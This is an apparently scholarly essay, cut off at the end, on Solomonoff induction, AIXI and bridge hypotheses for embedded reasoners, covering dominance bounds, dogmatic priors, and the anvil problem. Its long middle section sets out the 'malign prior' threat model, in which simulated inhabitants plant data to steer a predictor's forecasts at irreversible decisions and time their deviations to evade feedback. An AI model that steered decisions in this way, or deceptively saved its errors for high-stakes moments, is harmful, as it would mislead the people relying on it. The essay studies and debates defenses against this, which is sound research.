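The bridge prior P is the rival that matters most here. It needs one repair before the comparison works. In the simplest formula, each pair of universe and bridge yields one fixed stream of data, so P has no room for chance. On almost any sequence of coin flips, P's total loss then exceeds M's by an amount that grows without limit, though extremely slowly. The remedy is to let bridges use chance and to write b(x given u) for the probability that bridge b, applied to universe u, yields data that begin with x:

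P(x) = Σ 2^(−K(u)) · 2^(−K(b given u)) · b(x given u).

M dominates every semimeasure that a computer can approximate from below, and P is one of them. The computer goes through all pairs of universe and bridge, looks for ever shorter descriptions of them, and adds up the probability it has found so far. Therefore M(x) ≥ 2^(−K(P)) · P(x), where K(P) is the length of this procedure, not the length of any particular universe.

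P also dominates M if bridges may be any computable function. Take a universe u₀ in which nothing happens, and a bridge b that ignores u₀, feeds coin flips to the machine U and outputs whatever U prints. Bensinger would be unlikely to call b a bridge, but the formula allows it. This bridge yields x with probability M(x), and the pair (u₀, b) is one term of the sum, so P(x) ≥ 2^(−K(u₀) − K(b given u₀)) · M(x).

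So on any data, the total losses of the two priors differ by at most a fixed number of bits. Both constants are lengths of short recipes, presumably some hundreds of bits on a reasonable machine. That is small over a lifetime of data but large in a single decision. Only five bits separated Cai's two hypotheses about the colored tiles, so the two priors could be equivalent in this sense and still give opposite forecasts for the western tile. The next case, simulated worlds, depends on a constant of this kind.

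Which restrictions on bridges break the equivalence is less obvious than it looks.

| Change to the bridge prior | Does P still dominate M? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Each bridge bit costs two bits | Yes | The bridge that runs U gets less weight, but still a fixed amount |
| No bridge longer than 1,000 bits | Yes, if universes may be any program | A universe can print the data itself, and a short bridge copies them |
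| Bridges may not ignore the universe | Yes, if universes may be any program | The copying bridge does not ignore the universe |
| Universes and bridges must both meet a fixed, computable time limit | No | Some computable sequence escapes all the pairs |
| Only finite grids with deterministic laws, and bridges that match tiles to colors | No | Every stream eventually repeats itself, so P never learns the digits of π |

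Restricting bridges alone often achieves nothing, because the universe can perform the computation that the bridge no longer can. The critics would also have to restrict universes to exclude the unwanted pairs of universe and bridge, and would probably have to require that a bridge end at a physical object that does the reasoning. Nobody has stated that requirement precisely enough to test it.

M continues to dominate P under every change in the table. Deleting pairs or giving bridges less weight can only lower P(x). Scaling up the pairs that remain after a deletion, to restore the original total weight, raises their weights only by a constant factor. If the surviving pairs held a thousandth of the original weight, each gains about ten bits. Restricting the bridge prior can therefore reduce P's long-run loss by at most a constant, but can increase it without limit. The critics' case has to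 rest on those constant gains or on a standard other than long-run loss.

### Xia and Rob

In Bensinger's dialogue on AIXI, Xia, who defends AIXI, argues that if naturalized reasoners predict sensory data better, AIXI will eventually promote a naturalized program to the top of its hypotheses and use it from then on. Xia's reason is that AIXI always wins against programs in the limit, and naturalized agents are programs too. Rob, the critic, replies that a program gets promoted only if it is uniquely good at predicting AIXI's input, and asks which purely sensory data only a naturalized program could predict by simple means. Rob adds that containing a good reasoner is of little use by itself, since a machine that ran all programs without ever updating would also contain a copy of Rob but would make no use of it.

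Rob's comparison with a machine that never updates seems unfair, since Solomonoff induction does update and the bound already includes the loss from finding the right program. The point about being uniquely good is much stronger. Suppose program C, of 400 bits, describes the outside world correctly but continues the data as though nothing could happen to the chip, while program N, of 500 bits, includes the chip. As long as both predict the same data, the odds stay at 2^100 to 1 in favor of C, however many years go by. Then the robot falls into a pond, and water ruins part of its memory and garbles its camera images. Only N predicted this. If the robot keeps running, the garbled images eliminate C, and M has lost at most about 100 bits by giving C more weight. In that case, Xia is right about any later falls into a pond.

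Solomonoff described the same effect in a harmless setting. If a system has answered many algebra questions with few errors and the questions suddenly turn to linguistics, its low error rate won't continue. Solomonoff explains that a source that can answer questions on both subjects has a much longer description than one that can answer only algebra questions, so the bound on total error rises and allows more mistakes. For the robot, the ponds are the new subject. Even after years of accurate forecasts on dry land, the bound still allows errors about water, and if the first one destroys the robot, it can't benefit from the bound.

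Xia's argument also depends on being able to tell from the data which beliefs are better, but the robot gets no data about what happens after its destruction. Dominance concerns only the total weight of all programs that print x, so M can match every forecast that R makes and still put most of its weight on a program whose world ends where the robot's camera stops. An agent has a similar problem with actions that it never tries. Leike and Hutter note that AIXI learns to predict the value of the actions it takes but generally not of the alternatives. If AIXI never goes near the pond, wrong beliefs about what would have happened there may never add to its prediction loss.

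### Rivals and worlds outside the class

The bound requires that a computation can approximate the rival from below, and some rivals don't meet this condition. Suppose someone who knows the values of M builds a sequence by choosing, at every step, a bit to which M gives a probability of at most one half. A predictor with the same knowledge gets every bit right, while M's log loss grows by at least one bit per step, so no constant bounds the difference.

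Strengthening M does not solve this problem. Hutter's *On Generalized Computable Universal Priors and their Convergence* sorts priors into seven classes by how well a computer can calculate them, and checks, for each of the 49 pairings, whether the first class contains a prior that dominates every prior in the second. The results reduce to four basic cases. Dominance is possible in two of them, essentially through M, and impossible in the other two. Sterkenburg adds that if predictors can consult a device that solves uncomputable problems, the same kind of argument applies at that higher level and at every level above it.

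This does not help the critics if they use the bridge prior defined above, because P belongs to the class that M dominates. A bridge prior could beat M by more than a constant only if it were harder to compute than M, which would be an odd requirement for a theory meant for physical reasoners.

The true process may also lie outside the class. In *Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction*, Wei Dai imagines that an alien offers us a device that decides the truth of every statement in some powerful logic. By a theorem of Alfred Tarski, no description within that logic can define such a device. A version of Solomonoff induction built on the logic would therefore give the alien's claim a probability of zero, while a person would give it a small positive one. Dai's second argument is modeled on Berry's paradox. Any prior gives some objects a probability below one in N, where N is a gigantic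 number that is quick to write down. The phrase "the first object to which this prior gives a probability below one in N" is a short description of one of them, so Dai thinks a correct version of Occam's razor ought to give that object a higher probability. One commenter objected that the phrase should not count as a description because it does not help anyone compute the object.

Dai's arguments apply to any formal prior, so they don't favor bridges. A prior over computable universes can't represent the alien's device either. The arguments also don't affect the log-loss bound, which makes no assumption about where the data come from. In an uncomputable world M may predict badly, but each program will do at most a constant better. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Jan Leike's thesis, says that M may converge on some incomputable measures, so it may predict well in some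 of these worlds. A similar difficulty arises in a world that contains an ideal Solomonoff predictor, and dominance can fail once a reasoner has to predict its own actions as well as its percepts.

### The choice of universal machine

All the lengths so far depend on the machine U. Changing the machine adds at most a constant to the total prediction loss, because each machine's prior dominates every other's. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* concludes that Solomonoff induction succeeds in the long run even for terrible choices of U.

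However, the constant can be arbitrarily large. Leike and Hutter observe that M makes at most K(x) errors on a deterministic sequence x. On a machine whose shortest program is longer than m bits, this bound does not guarantee fewer than m errors, so it is no use to a robot that will receive only m bits in total.

Solomonoff calls the dependence on a machine a "Necessary Feature", because a designer uses the choice of machine to put in what they know before the data arrive. The same universal prior will work for all problems, but poorly for most of them, with errors that shrink very slowly. A designer who expects certain concepts to be useful can give them short names in the machine's instruction set.

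The critics' proposal can therefore also be read as a request for a particular universal machine, one whose instruction set gives physical laws, chips and sensors short descriptions. Sterkenburg reports a representation theorem that the priors universal machines produce are exactly the mixtures of all lower semicomputable semimeasures with computable positive weights. An unrestricted bridge prior is such a mixture if we measure laws and bridges by their length in a fixed code, so that the weights are computable. It should then be the universal prior of some machine. On this reading, a defender who already accepts that the machine is a free choice has no principled reason to refuse the request.

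For an agent the choice is far more dangerous. Leike and Hutter build what they call a dogmatic prior. Start with any computable policy, such as doing nothing, and an ordinary universal prior ξ over environments. Then construct an environment ν that behaves exactly as ξ predicts while the agent follows the policy, and that pays a reward of zero forever after the first departure from it. Finally, mix the two:

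ξ′ = ½ · ν + (ε/2) · ξ.

Rewards lie between 0 and 1. With ε = 0.01, AIXI gives ν a probability of about 99%. It keeps that belief while it follows the policy of doing nothing, because ν and ξ then predict the same percepts. Departing from the policy therefore has an expected value below 0.01, so AIXI does nothing as long as it expects more than 0.01 from doing nothing.

As a predictor, ξ′ is nearly as good as ξ. Whatever the actions, it gives every series of percepts at least 1/200 of the probability that ξ does, so its total log loss is never more than eight bits higher. Eight bits makes little difference in the table for the 500-bit rival, but here it is enough to paralyze the agent. The equivalence of M and P therefore doesn't prove that an agent would act equally well with either. Nor does the result show that an agent would act better with P, since a designer could build a dogmatic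 version of a bridge prior in the same way.

Leike and Hutter also construct an "indifference prior" for an agent with a lifetime of m steps. The prior's machine scrambles the agent's actions with the first m bits of each program. Averaged over all programs, the percepts no longer depend on the actions, so every policy looks equally good. They call this machine unnatural because it has no programs of m bits or fewer, but nobody has a definition of "natural" that would exclude it.

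### Does the theorem support simplicity?

Both sides appeal to Occam's razor, but Sterkenburg (2016), in *Solomonoff Prediction and Occam's Razor*, argues that the convergence theorem does not justify it. He rejects the argument that because Solomonoff induction prefers short programs and provably learns the truth, a preference for simplicity leads to the truth. The proof requires only that the true source have positive weight. If we swap the weights of A and D in the toy machine with four programs, so that the longest program becomes the heaviest, the proof still holds with different constants. It relies on the assumption that a computation can at least approximate the source, which Sterkenburg calls effectiveness. A predictor that assumes the source is effective will do well if it is, just as Bayesian predictors in general do well when their assumptions are true.

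In the later chapter, Sterkenburg adds that the link with program length depends on how one chooses to write M. One can obtain the same family of priors by feeding the machines biased coin flips, or input from many other random sources, and then a program's weight no longer depends on its length alone. So in the dispute about embedded reasoners, anyone who prefers to start from the shortest program, or from the simplest universe with the simplest bridge, needs an argument other than this theorem.

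### What a real computer can copy

No robot runs M, and Putnam's diagonal argument applies to any predictor a robot runs instead. For every computable predictor, there is a sequence on which it loses at least one bit at every step, even though some other program predicts that sequence perfectly.

Levin's larger class was meant to avoid this problem, but Sterkenburg shows that the problem remains for M's predictions, which are ratios such as M(x1)/M(x). Suppose that a computation could approximate these predictions from below. A program could then print ones until the approximation shows that M gives the next 1 a probability above one half, print a 0, and start again. Each run of ones must end, because an endless run would make the sequence computable and M would learn to predict the ones. The program therefore prints infinitely many 0s, and M gives a 1 a probability above one half just before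 each of them. This contradicts the fact that M learns every computable sequence. So M's predictions are only computable in the limit, which means that successive approximations converge to the right value but may get worse along the way.

A robot's designer has to stop approximating at some point and act on the result. If the stopping rule is computable, so is the robot's predictor, and by Putnam's argument it can never copy some programs. Xia's claim that AIXI always wins against programs therefore applies to AIXI but not to any machine that somebody could build. Sterkenburg also doubts that "approximate Solomonoff induction" is useful advice, because any computable predictor counts as an approximation under some choice of universal machine and resource limits.

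The philosopher Sven Neth turned this into a dilemma for defenders of Solomonoff induction in 2023, as Sterkenburg reports. When critics complain that different universal machines yield different predictions, defenders reply that the predictions converge as data accumulate, and when critics complain that nobody can compute M, they reply that one can approximate it. They can give either reply but not both, because two computable approximations need not converge. Each approximation fails to learn some computable sequence, and the two sequences may differ, so the approximations may disagree forever.

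The dilemma weakens the equivalence between M and the bridge prior P in the same way. If one robot runs an approximation of M and another runs an approximation of P, no theorem guarantees that their total losses stay within a constant of each other. Which robot would do better depends on what their designers left out to make the calculation finish.

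## Simulated worlds: where a constant difference between priors matters

Leike and Hutter's dogmatic prior misleads an agent because they chose its machine for that purpose. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued in a 2016 blog post that an ordinary universal prior might also mislead its users. Some of its short programs compute universes with intelligent inhabitants, who might try to influence anyone who relies on the prior. Christiano called the prior "malign" for this reason. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (Xu, 2020) sets out the argument in detail. The argument sounds far-fetched, but it bears directly on bridge hypotheses, because the true explanation of a robot's data could receive less weight than one involving these inhabitants, mainly because of the bits needed to locate the robot.

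### How the inhabitants of a program could steer a prediction

A program that computes a universe with living things in it may be very short. Xu's example is Conway's Game of Life, a cellular automaton like Cai's world. Xu guesses that the rules take about 4 bytes, a starting pattern that leads to intelligent life takes 8, and an instruction to read one cell at regular intervals takes 2. Xu rounds the total up to 16 bytes, or 128 bits, and considers anything from 10 to 1,000 bytes reasonable. The universal prior does not penalize running time, so the program can run for as long as evolution takes.

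If the inhabitants discover how simple their laws are, they can infer that programs that compute their universe and print some part of it have a lot of weight in the universal prior. They can then look for a part that is easy to specify and that they can control, and write data there. Any program that reads that part will print what they wrote.

The inhabitants would look for places in other universes where somebody is about to make an important decision with the universal prior, and imitate the data that this person has seen. Xu guesses that between one universe in a million and one in a billion uses a machine that favors these particular simulators, and that one decision in a thousand is important. By ignoring everything else, the simulators give each stream they do imitate 30 to 40 bits more weight than if they spread their effort evenly. Christiano calls this the anthropic update. Solomonoff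 induction can't make the same update, because nothing in its prior favors data that somebody is feeding to a Solomonoff predictor.

The honest program computes our universe, finds the camera in it and decodes the camera's signal. The simulators' program contains no description of the camera, since its inhabitants found the camera themselves. Xu argues that the program also needs no extra bits to predict correctly for years and then deviate, because the inhabitants come up with that plan on their own.

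### A lead of 42 bits

Suppose a robot's owner will make an irreversible decision based on Solomonoff induction's prediction of the next bit of the robot's camera feed. The 128 bits for the simulators' universe come from Xu, and the number of bits for the camera's location is close to Hutter's estimate of 111 for locating one person. The other numbers below are invented.

| What the program must specify | Honest program | Simulators' program |
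|---|---|---|
| The laws of our universe | 400 | 400 |
| Where the camera is | 110 | – |
| How to read camera data off the physics | 90 | – |
| The simulators' universe and output channel | – | 128 |
| Which of the important streams in our universe to imitate | – | 30 |
| Total | 600 | 558 |

Our laws add 400 bits to the simulators' program as well, assuming the simulators divide their effort among universes according to simplicity. The two programs have printed the same bits so far, so the odds are 2^42 to one, or about four trillion to one, in favor of the simulators' program. Suppose the simulators now print a 0 where the camera will deliver a 1. Solomonoff induction gives the 1 a probability of about 2^(−42), and the owner makes the wrong decision.

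This costs the predictor 42 bits of log loss. The 1 eliminates the simulators' program, and the predictor follows the honest program from then on. The loss is within the theorem's bound, which allows a total of up to 600 bits more than the honest program's loss. If the simulators' universe had taken 180 bits instead of 128, the honest program would have been ahead by ten bits, or about a thousand to one, and the owner would have decided correctly. Nobody can estimate any of these entries to within 50 bits.

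The simulators don't have to be certain to act. In replies to *Response to What does the universal prior actually look like* (Cohen, 2021), a rebuttal by the AI safety researcher Michael Cohen, Christiano notes that a civilization with only a 1% chance of acting on such a plan loses about 7 bits. In the example, it would still lead by 35 bits. If the odds are already 1,000 to 1 in the simulators' favor, they have 99.9% of the posterior, and halving their chance of acting only lowers this to 99.8%.

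Running more simulations adds less weight than it seems to. Wei Dai compared a real planet with a trillion copies that a colonizing civilization builds elsewhere in the same universe. Dai argued that each copy has about as much weight as the original, so the copies together far outweigh it. A comment on *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (Wyeth, 2025) also relied on the number of simulations, and Wyeth replied that a trillion simulations do not get a trillion times the weight of one. The copies have to share their universe's weight, because picking one out of a trillion takes about 40 bits.

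John Wentworth, reviewing Xu's post, objected that with enough data Solomonoff induction predicts as well as the best program, so simulators who keep deviating lose all their influence. He concluded that the danger arises only in special circumstances, for example when the predictions affect the world. A reply argued that the simulators can save their deviations for important decisions where feedback never comes or comes too late. This seems right, because the bound on the predictor's total loss doesn't restrict when the simulators can cause it.

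### Bridges and naturalized induction have the same problem

The bridge prior, as defined so far, gives no protection. The simulators' universe has simple laws, and "read this output channel" is a simple bridge, so the pair gets a high prior probability, with about the same advantage as under the universal prior. Vanessa Kosoy, who developed infra-Bayesian physicalism, likewise argued in a review of Xu's post that malign hypotheses gain an advantage because their bridge rules take fewer bits to specify. In her view, any sufficiently powerful Cartesian reasoner that prefers simple explanations is at risk, whether or not it uses Solomonoff induction.

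Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at MIRI, asked in *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* (2017) whether naturalized induction would solve the problem. In Taylor's example, people feed a predictor a string of bits from a sensor, and the next bits will come from a human who thinks for a year in a sealed room. The people hope to use the prediction to learn the human's conclusions a year early. Taylor thought that a naturalized predictor might make the anthropic update itself, which would remove the simulators' original advantage.

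Taylor then described a second attack, which she called simulation warfare. Alien civilizations could build many naturalized predictors, feed them the same string, and follow it with a manipulative message. If the aliens guess the string well, most of the predictors that ever receive it will receive the aliens' message next. On many reasonable theories of how to count observers, a naturalized predictor that estimates which physical predictor it is should therefore predict the message. Declaring simulations unreal would not help much, because the aliens could use real planets as "zoos" and use nanobots to influence what the human in the room says.

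One could give more weight to predictors whose decisions affect a larger part of the universe, since a natural Earth would normally have more influence than a zoo. Taylor was pessimistic about this because the designers would have to know which regions of space are valuable before they had a working method of induction, and the aliens could exploit any mistake. For example, the aliens could give their zoos a region that the formula wrongly rates as important.

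Simulation warfare differs from the original argument because it depends on what actually exists. If aliens have built a million copies of the sealed room, then expecting their message is arguably correct, so it is harder to call that expectation a fault in the prior.

### A large fixed budget for bridges

Kosoy suggested a repair in a 2021 forum discussion with Christiano about a method of Cohen's, in which a predictor defers to a human whenever its plausible hypotheses disagree. The number of times it has to ask the human grows with the ratio of the malign hypotheses' weight to the true hypothesis's weight. This ratio is about four trillion in the example above, and Christiano thought there was a significant chance that it is 2^100 or more.

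Kosoy's idea was to penalize laws for their length and bridges for their computing time. Her sketch defines the prior by a sampling procedure. The procedure draws a program h from the universal prior and a number n with probability proportional to n^(−1−α), where α is a small positive number, so that very large values of n are quite likely. It then fills in at random the transition table of a finite automaton with n states, a machine that reads one symbol at a time and looks up its next state in the table. The data are the automaton's output when it reads the output of h.

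Every hypothesis then comes with a large bridge, even if it doesn't need one, so Kosoy expected the simulators to lose their advantage. She conjectured that two agents with this prior, in the same universe and with roughly the same information, should end up with similar beliefs as α approaches zero. This would matter because the malign argument depends on who is reasoning. Simulators have a motive to imitate a powerful AI's data but hardly any to imitate a farmer's, so the AI may conclude that it is in a simulation while the farmer does not. Kosoy thought some theorem of this kind should be provable but offered no proof. She also noted that both the change to the prior and the source of the trouble amount to only a constant factor.

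Christiano had considered something similar and had run into trouble with giant universes that perform every possible computation. If the prior didn't penalize a bridge's complexity, the bridge could pick out whichever computation fits the data. Kosoy answered that a more complex bridge is still less probable. To pick out a program of length n, the bridge needs a particular automaton with about n states. The chance that a random automaton with m states contains it is roughly m^(−n), if m is much larger than n. With m = 1,000 and n = 50, this is about 2^(−500), far less than the 2^(−50) the program would have had as physics.

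This calculation answers Christiano's worry but raises a doubt about the repair. An honest bridge that needs a particular 50-state automaton would also incur a penalty of hundreds of bits, while simulators who broadcast finished camera data need only a one-state automaton that copies its input. Reducing α doesn't remove this difference, because it lowers the probability of every small automaton by about the same factor. Either the sketch would have to change, or a large share of random automata would have to work as honest bridges, which seems unlikely.

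Christiano's main objection was that bridges are only one of several ways a written-down prior could be wrong. Others are the missing anthropic update and the choice of programming language, and he feared that an attacker would find any mistake the designers made. He preferred to make the predictor as good a reasoner as the attackers, so that it notices whatever they notice. For example, if simulators realize that certain decisions are especially important, the predictor should realize this too and give more weight to being in such a situation.

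Kosoy was more optimistic. She argued that a prior that wrongly favors some kind of universe also favors simulators who live in that kind of universe. Those simulators would tend to share the bias and target universes like their own, which makes them weaker competitors in ours. She also argued that if our laws of physics were much easier to describe as part of a malign simulation, then we would very probably be in one, but she later withdrew this argument. Her later work on infra-Bayesian physicalism removes bridge rules from the hypotheses. She said this would at least make the problem manageable, for instance by having the AI act only when it is confident enough. Another participant replied that such a threshold works only if the honest hypothesis is within about 30 bits of the malign ones, so a 42-bit lead for the malign hypotheses would be too large.

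### Penalties on running time

The simulators' program has to run for an extremely long time before it prints anything useful, because life must first evolve, take control of its universe, work out physics and study other universes. A speed prior like Schmidhuber's therefore looks like a natural defense.

In the version Xu describes, the penalty is the logarithm of the running time. This is mild, since a program that takes a million times as long as another loses only 20 bits to it. Simulators who led by 42 bits would still lead by 22 if their program were a million times slower than the honest one. The honest program is also very slow, because it computes our entire universe until somebody switches on the camera. Xu adds that a universe with very fast simulators could still win. He also reports an argument by the AI researcher Evan Hubinger that fast programs can be malign too. A fast program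 may search for a neural network and then run it. If finding a fast network takes longer than finding a slow one, the fastest program overall may be one that uses a network that wastes time on other goals.

Taylor had another reason to doubt that a speed prior would work. The malign hypothesis can be an efficient general reasoner that knows the laws of physics and estimates, as a person might, how likely it is that Earth is in a zoo, without computing the aliens' universe step by step. Such a program could be both short and fast. One commenter did not see how it could determine what the aliens would write without simulating them, or how "an Earth under alien control" could receive more weight than "an Earth". The second objection is good if there is only one kind of alien, but the combined weight of a great many simple kinds may still be large.

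A much harsher penalty might succeed. Taylor reports Christiano's view that neural networks are probably harmless if they never reuse a parameter, because each step of computation then needs its own parameters, and simulating a civilization would take an absurd number of them.

One can also impose a strict time limit. A commenter on Wyeth's post proposed considering only programs up to a certain length that finish within a certain time, and noted that a version of the log-loss bound still holds relative to every program in this class. Another commenter replied that such a limit usually excludes the program for our own universe, which takes a great deal of computation to run. The predictor would then have to rely on efficient approximations, and one of these might be a general reasoner with its own aims, which could stay within the bound while choosing when to make its errors. The first commenter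 accepted approximations, since most of science outside particle physics consists of them. For an embedded reasoner, though, a strict limit removes the program that derives the robot's chip from fundamental physics, so the robot could learn about damage to its chip only from approximate models.

### Could the simulators do it?

Cohen argued that the simulators cannot know how to make their universe print what they want. He pictured a Turing machine that computes their universe on its work tapes and writes its predictions on a separate output tape. Nothing on the output tape affects the work tapes, so the simulators never learn what the machine has printed. For every machine that writes a 1 in a given situation, there is an equally simple one that writes a 0. Cohen thought the simulators would do best to carry on as usual.

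Christiano replied that this uncertainty counts equally against the honest program, since a camera on Earth has no special connection to an output tape either. The inhabitants need to influence only some of the machines that compute their universe, and they can use many channels at once. They might encode the data in the most energetic events in their history, in clumps of matter the size of stars, or in vast numbers of cameras. Christiano thought a simple rule was much more likely to read one of these than an ordinary camera whose builders never thought about such rules.

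The exchange includes one of the few attempts to quantify the argument. Cohen compared the simulators with a harmless program that itself searches for important data streams, and so makes the anthropic update without containing any inhabitants. He also gave ranges for what his estimates might be after an hour's thought.

| What has to happen | Cohen's estimate in bits | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligent life arises | 18 | 10–50 |
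| The machine has not yet begun to print | 18 | 10–30 |
| The inhabitants guess correctly how it prints | 40 | 18–150 |
| They decide to imitate important streams | 15 | 8–35 |
| They decide to deviate later | 5 | 1–12 |
| Total for the simulators | 96 | |
| Harmless program that searches for important streams | 30 | 18–100 |

On these figures the harmless program has a 66-bit advantage. Cohen soon reduced the 40-bit estimate to 25, which lowers the advantage to 51 bits. Christiano answered that a program could also scan universes for signals that civilizations deliberately make easy to find, and that this should be simpler than scanning for important decisions. Cohen agreed that such a scan would take considerably fewer bits than the first three rows, and guessed that the two kinds of search are within 8 to 15 bits of each other. The remaining 20 bits, for the decisions to imitate and then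 deviate, imply that only about one civilization in a million tries this. Christiano found that surprisingly low but not indefensible. Two people who had thought hard about the question thus disagreed by dozens of bits, enough to reverse the answer.

The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist raised a computational problem for the simulators in *Am I confused about the "malign universal prior" argument?* (2024). Nobody in a computable universe can compute the universal prior or simulate anyone who uses it, so the simulators could study only people who use some computable substitute. If that substitute runs the simulators' own universe among its programs, then the simulators are simulating themselves, with a delay at every level. By the time their simulation reaches the moment when someone reads their output, that moment may be in their own distant past. A practical substitute would also favor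 fast programs, so it would give little weight to slow universes full of irrelevant galaxies. In nostalgebraist's view, the simulators can influence only the universal prior, which they can't reason about well enough, and not the practical predictors they can reason about.

One commenter replied that manipulation rarely requires a complete simulation. One of ten experts advising a government can guess which signals will win its trust without simulating the government and the other nine experts. This example shows that a shortcut can exist, but not that one exists here, where the simulators must reproduce somebody's camera feed bit by bit.

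### Probabilities and stakes

David Matolcsi argued in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument* (2024) that the argument does not depend on the universal prior. In his story, humanity is deciding whether to go to war with some aliens or give in to them, and asks an honest superintelligent oracle which choice its president will approve of ten years later. The oracle reasons that simulations of such a pivotal moment take few resources and therefore probably outnumber the real one. It also estimates that most simulators have values closer to the aliens' and would reward giving in. So it predicts that the president will approve of giving in, although war would have turned out better in reality. This is the ordinary simulation argument, which relies on there being many simulations rather than on one being simple to specify.

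Matolcsi thinks the main mistake was to ask for a probability. A decision in the real world affects far more than the same decision in a small, short-lived simulation, so an agent that weights each possibility by what is at stake should mostly act as if it were in the real world, even if it thinks it probably isn't. This is a strong reply for an agent whose values are already correct. A commenter on Taylor's post had made a similar suggestion, but recognized that if an AI learns what to value by predicting a human teacher, simulators who control those predictions also control its values.

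Wyeth long rejected the argument because he thought that if the universal prior gives weight to simulators, then so should we. He partly changed his mind in 2025. Solomonoff induction has no built-in assumption that its data come from a computer inside a robot rather than from the inside of a star or a cloud of dust. A human designer can take for granted that anything reasoning about our universe is part of it, but the honest program must encode this fact in full. The simulators' program can encode most of it in few bits, because the simulators care only about data that reach a decision maker. Wyeth could not tell whether this saves more bits than it takes to describe the simulators' universe.

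He also listed what the simulators would need. Their universe must be simple and must produce intelligent life fairly early, because pointing to a very late moment may take many bits. The inhabitants must have a great deal of computing power, care about what happens in other universes, and perhaps coordinate with rival simulators. Our universe must be computable, and the reasoner in it must be able to work out what the simulators want. The simulators also lose weight each time they might have intervened and did not. Moments simple enough to be worth singling out become rarer over time, so the reasoner eventually learns that nobody is going to intervene. Wyeth expects this to happen slowly enough that the fear of intervention affects decisions for many years. He guesses that the universal prior is probably not malign in practice. Any robot would have to run an approximation of the prior, and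 Wyeth leaves open whether the argument applies to approximations.

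## The anvil: predicting one's own death

Simulators in other universes could harm a robot only by corrupting its predictions, but an anvil landing on its chip would end them. The wiki entry *Anvil Problem* quotes Yudkowsky's objection that AIXI, like its computable version AIXItl, would sooner or later smash its own hardware with an anvil out of curiosity. He argues that neither can conceive of an outside event that changes how it computes.

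### Why AIXI might try it

AIXI experiments when it expects to gain more reward than it loses by trying. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it earns a reward of 0.5 per step and has 1,000 steps left. It assigns 1% probability to the hypothesis that smashing the case around its chip with an anvil doubles its reward from then on. On every other hypothesis, the experiment wastes one step and changes nothing else. AIXI expects to gain about 5 and lose about 0.5 by experimenting, so it drops the anvil.

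Suppose AIXI also gives some probability to the hypothesis that the anvil ends all rewards. It would lose about 500 if this were true, so a probability of roughly 0.9% is enough to stop it. That is about the same probability as it gives the windfall.

Nobody has proved that AIXI would give death less weight than this. In Bensinger's dialogue *The Problem with AIXI*, the critic, Rob, admits that it is hard to say what AIXI would expect after the blow. If AIXI has spent its whole life in a laboratory, it will probably expect to keep seeing the laboratory. If it has noticed that grit sometimes collects on its lens, it might expect to see better without the camera.

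### Halting programs and the DEATH symbol

Xia, who defends AIXI in the dialogue, tries several ways of giving it a concept of death. The final step up to which AIXI counts rewards could serve as its death, but programmers set that step in advance and an accident can come sooner. One could delete every program in which high rewards continue after a sign of imminent death, but somebody would have to list every camera image that might precede a death. Xia also suggests starting AIXI in a simulated hell, so that it fears going back there. Rob replies that a fear that strong would distort AIXI's other beliefs, while a weaker one would not stop AIXI from testing it.

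The more serious proposal adds a third symbol, 2, to the alphabet of 0 and 1 to stand for death. Rob objects that a label changes nothing, because AIXI could predict a 2 and then more 0s and 1s. Xia therefore deletes all programs that print anything else after a 2. Xia notes that one might as well then allow programs that halt, since "the machine that supplies my experiences stops" is a fair description of death.

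Bensinger answers that a program that prints the data so far and then halts is longer than one that prints the same data and carries on, because it needs an extra rule for halting, which it has never used. The robot has never died, so no past observation favors the longer program. The same applies to a program that prints the data and then prints DEATH forever.

In Xia's counterexample, a Solomonoff predictor that has seen 12, 10, 8, 6, 4 should give considerable weight to 2, 0, 0, 0 and so on, although it has never seen a 0. Rob accepts the example but doubts that an agent's experience would look like this. He argues that by the time AIXI reaches a cliff, it has a complicated history in which every run of zeros has ended and every punishment has stopped. He compares AIXI to a person who has hurt themselves several times this morning while making toast, and who does not conclude that the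 universe will end at the next attempt.

The argument about length is correct but incomplete, because the effect depends on how much shorter the other program is. If removing the rule saves five bits, the halting program still has about 3% of the combined weight, which is more than the 0.9% in the example. If it saves 50 bits, the halting program's weight is negligible. The universal prior also already includes programs whose output ends. Program D in the toy machine printed 0101 and then stopped printing, without a halt instruction. A program can do this because it is running a computation that never finishes.

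### What a physics program prints after the blow

The number of extra bits depends on how a program produces its data. One program might simulate the physics of the laboratory, including the robot, and use a short routine to read the robot's data off the simulation. The simulated anvil crushes the simulated chip without any special rule, because the crushing follows from the simulated physics. The program's output after that depends on the routine.

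| Routine for reading the data | Output after the anvil lands | Extra bits for this ending |
|---|---|---|
| Print each number the camera delivers to the chip | Nothing, while the program waits for the next number | None |
| At every tick, print 1 if a certain wire carries a voltage and 0 if not | Zeros forever | None |
| At every tick, decode whatever matter is at the chip's location | Whatever iron and debris happen to decode to | None |
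| Print the camera's numbers, and if there is no camera, compute what one would have shown | The laboratory, as before | A description of a camera and a rule for when to use it, perhaps hundreds |
| Print the camera's numbers, but stop at step n | Nothing after step n, whether or not an anvil falls | About 30 to 40 if n is a typical number near a billion |

All five routines fit a life without accidents equally well. The first is the important case for Bensinger's argument. It needs no stopping rule or step number, because the simulated physics determines when the data end, and a program that carries on as if nothing had happened is longer. The last routine is closer to what Bensinger had in mind. It halts at an arbitrary step and has to contain the number of that step, so its prior weight is between a billion and a trillion times smaller than that of the same program without the halt.

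A commenter on *The Problem with AIXI* made much the same objection without the table. The commenter argued that programs that make unrealistic predictions only about what happens to AIXI after it smashes itself must treat one piece of the universe as special, which makes them longer. Another participant replied that every program must single out that piece, because the data come from there. But all five routines contain the bits for finding the chip, and the fourth needs more bits to replace a camera that no longer exists.

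Several points still support the critics. The third routine is about as short as the first two, and debris might decode to high rewards, which would give AIXI a new reason to explore. A rougher program that describes rooms and objects but not chips may also be much shorter than a simulation of physics. The simulation would eventually overcome that disadvantage if it predicted the camera images even slightly better. If it gained 0.01 bits per image at 30 images per second, it would make up a 300-bit difference in length in about 17 minutes. But nobody knows how large the gain per image or the difference in length would be for a real robot.

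Actions add another difficulty, because AIXI's hypotheses receive them as free input. The program therefore has to overwrite whatever the simulated chip would have sent to the motors. This already makes the chip an exception to the simulated physics, and it is unclear which version of the exception is simplest once the chip is gone. The table therefore refutes the claim that stopping always takes extra bits, but it does not establish that AIXI would spare its chip.

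### The missing probability as a chance of death

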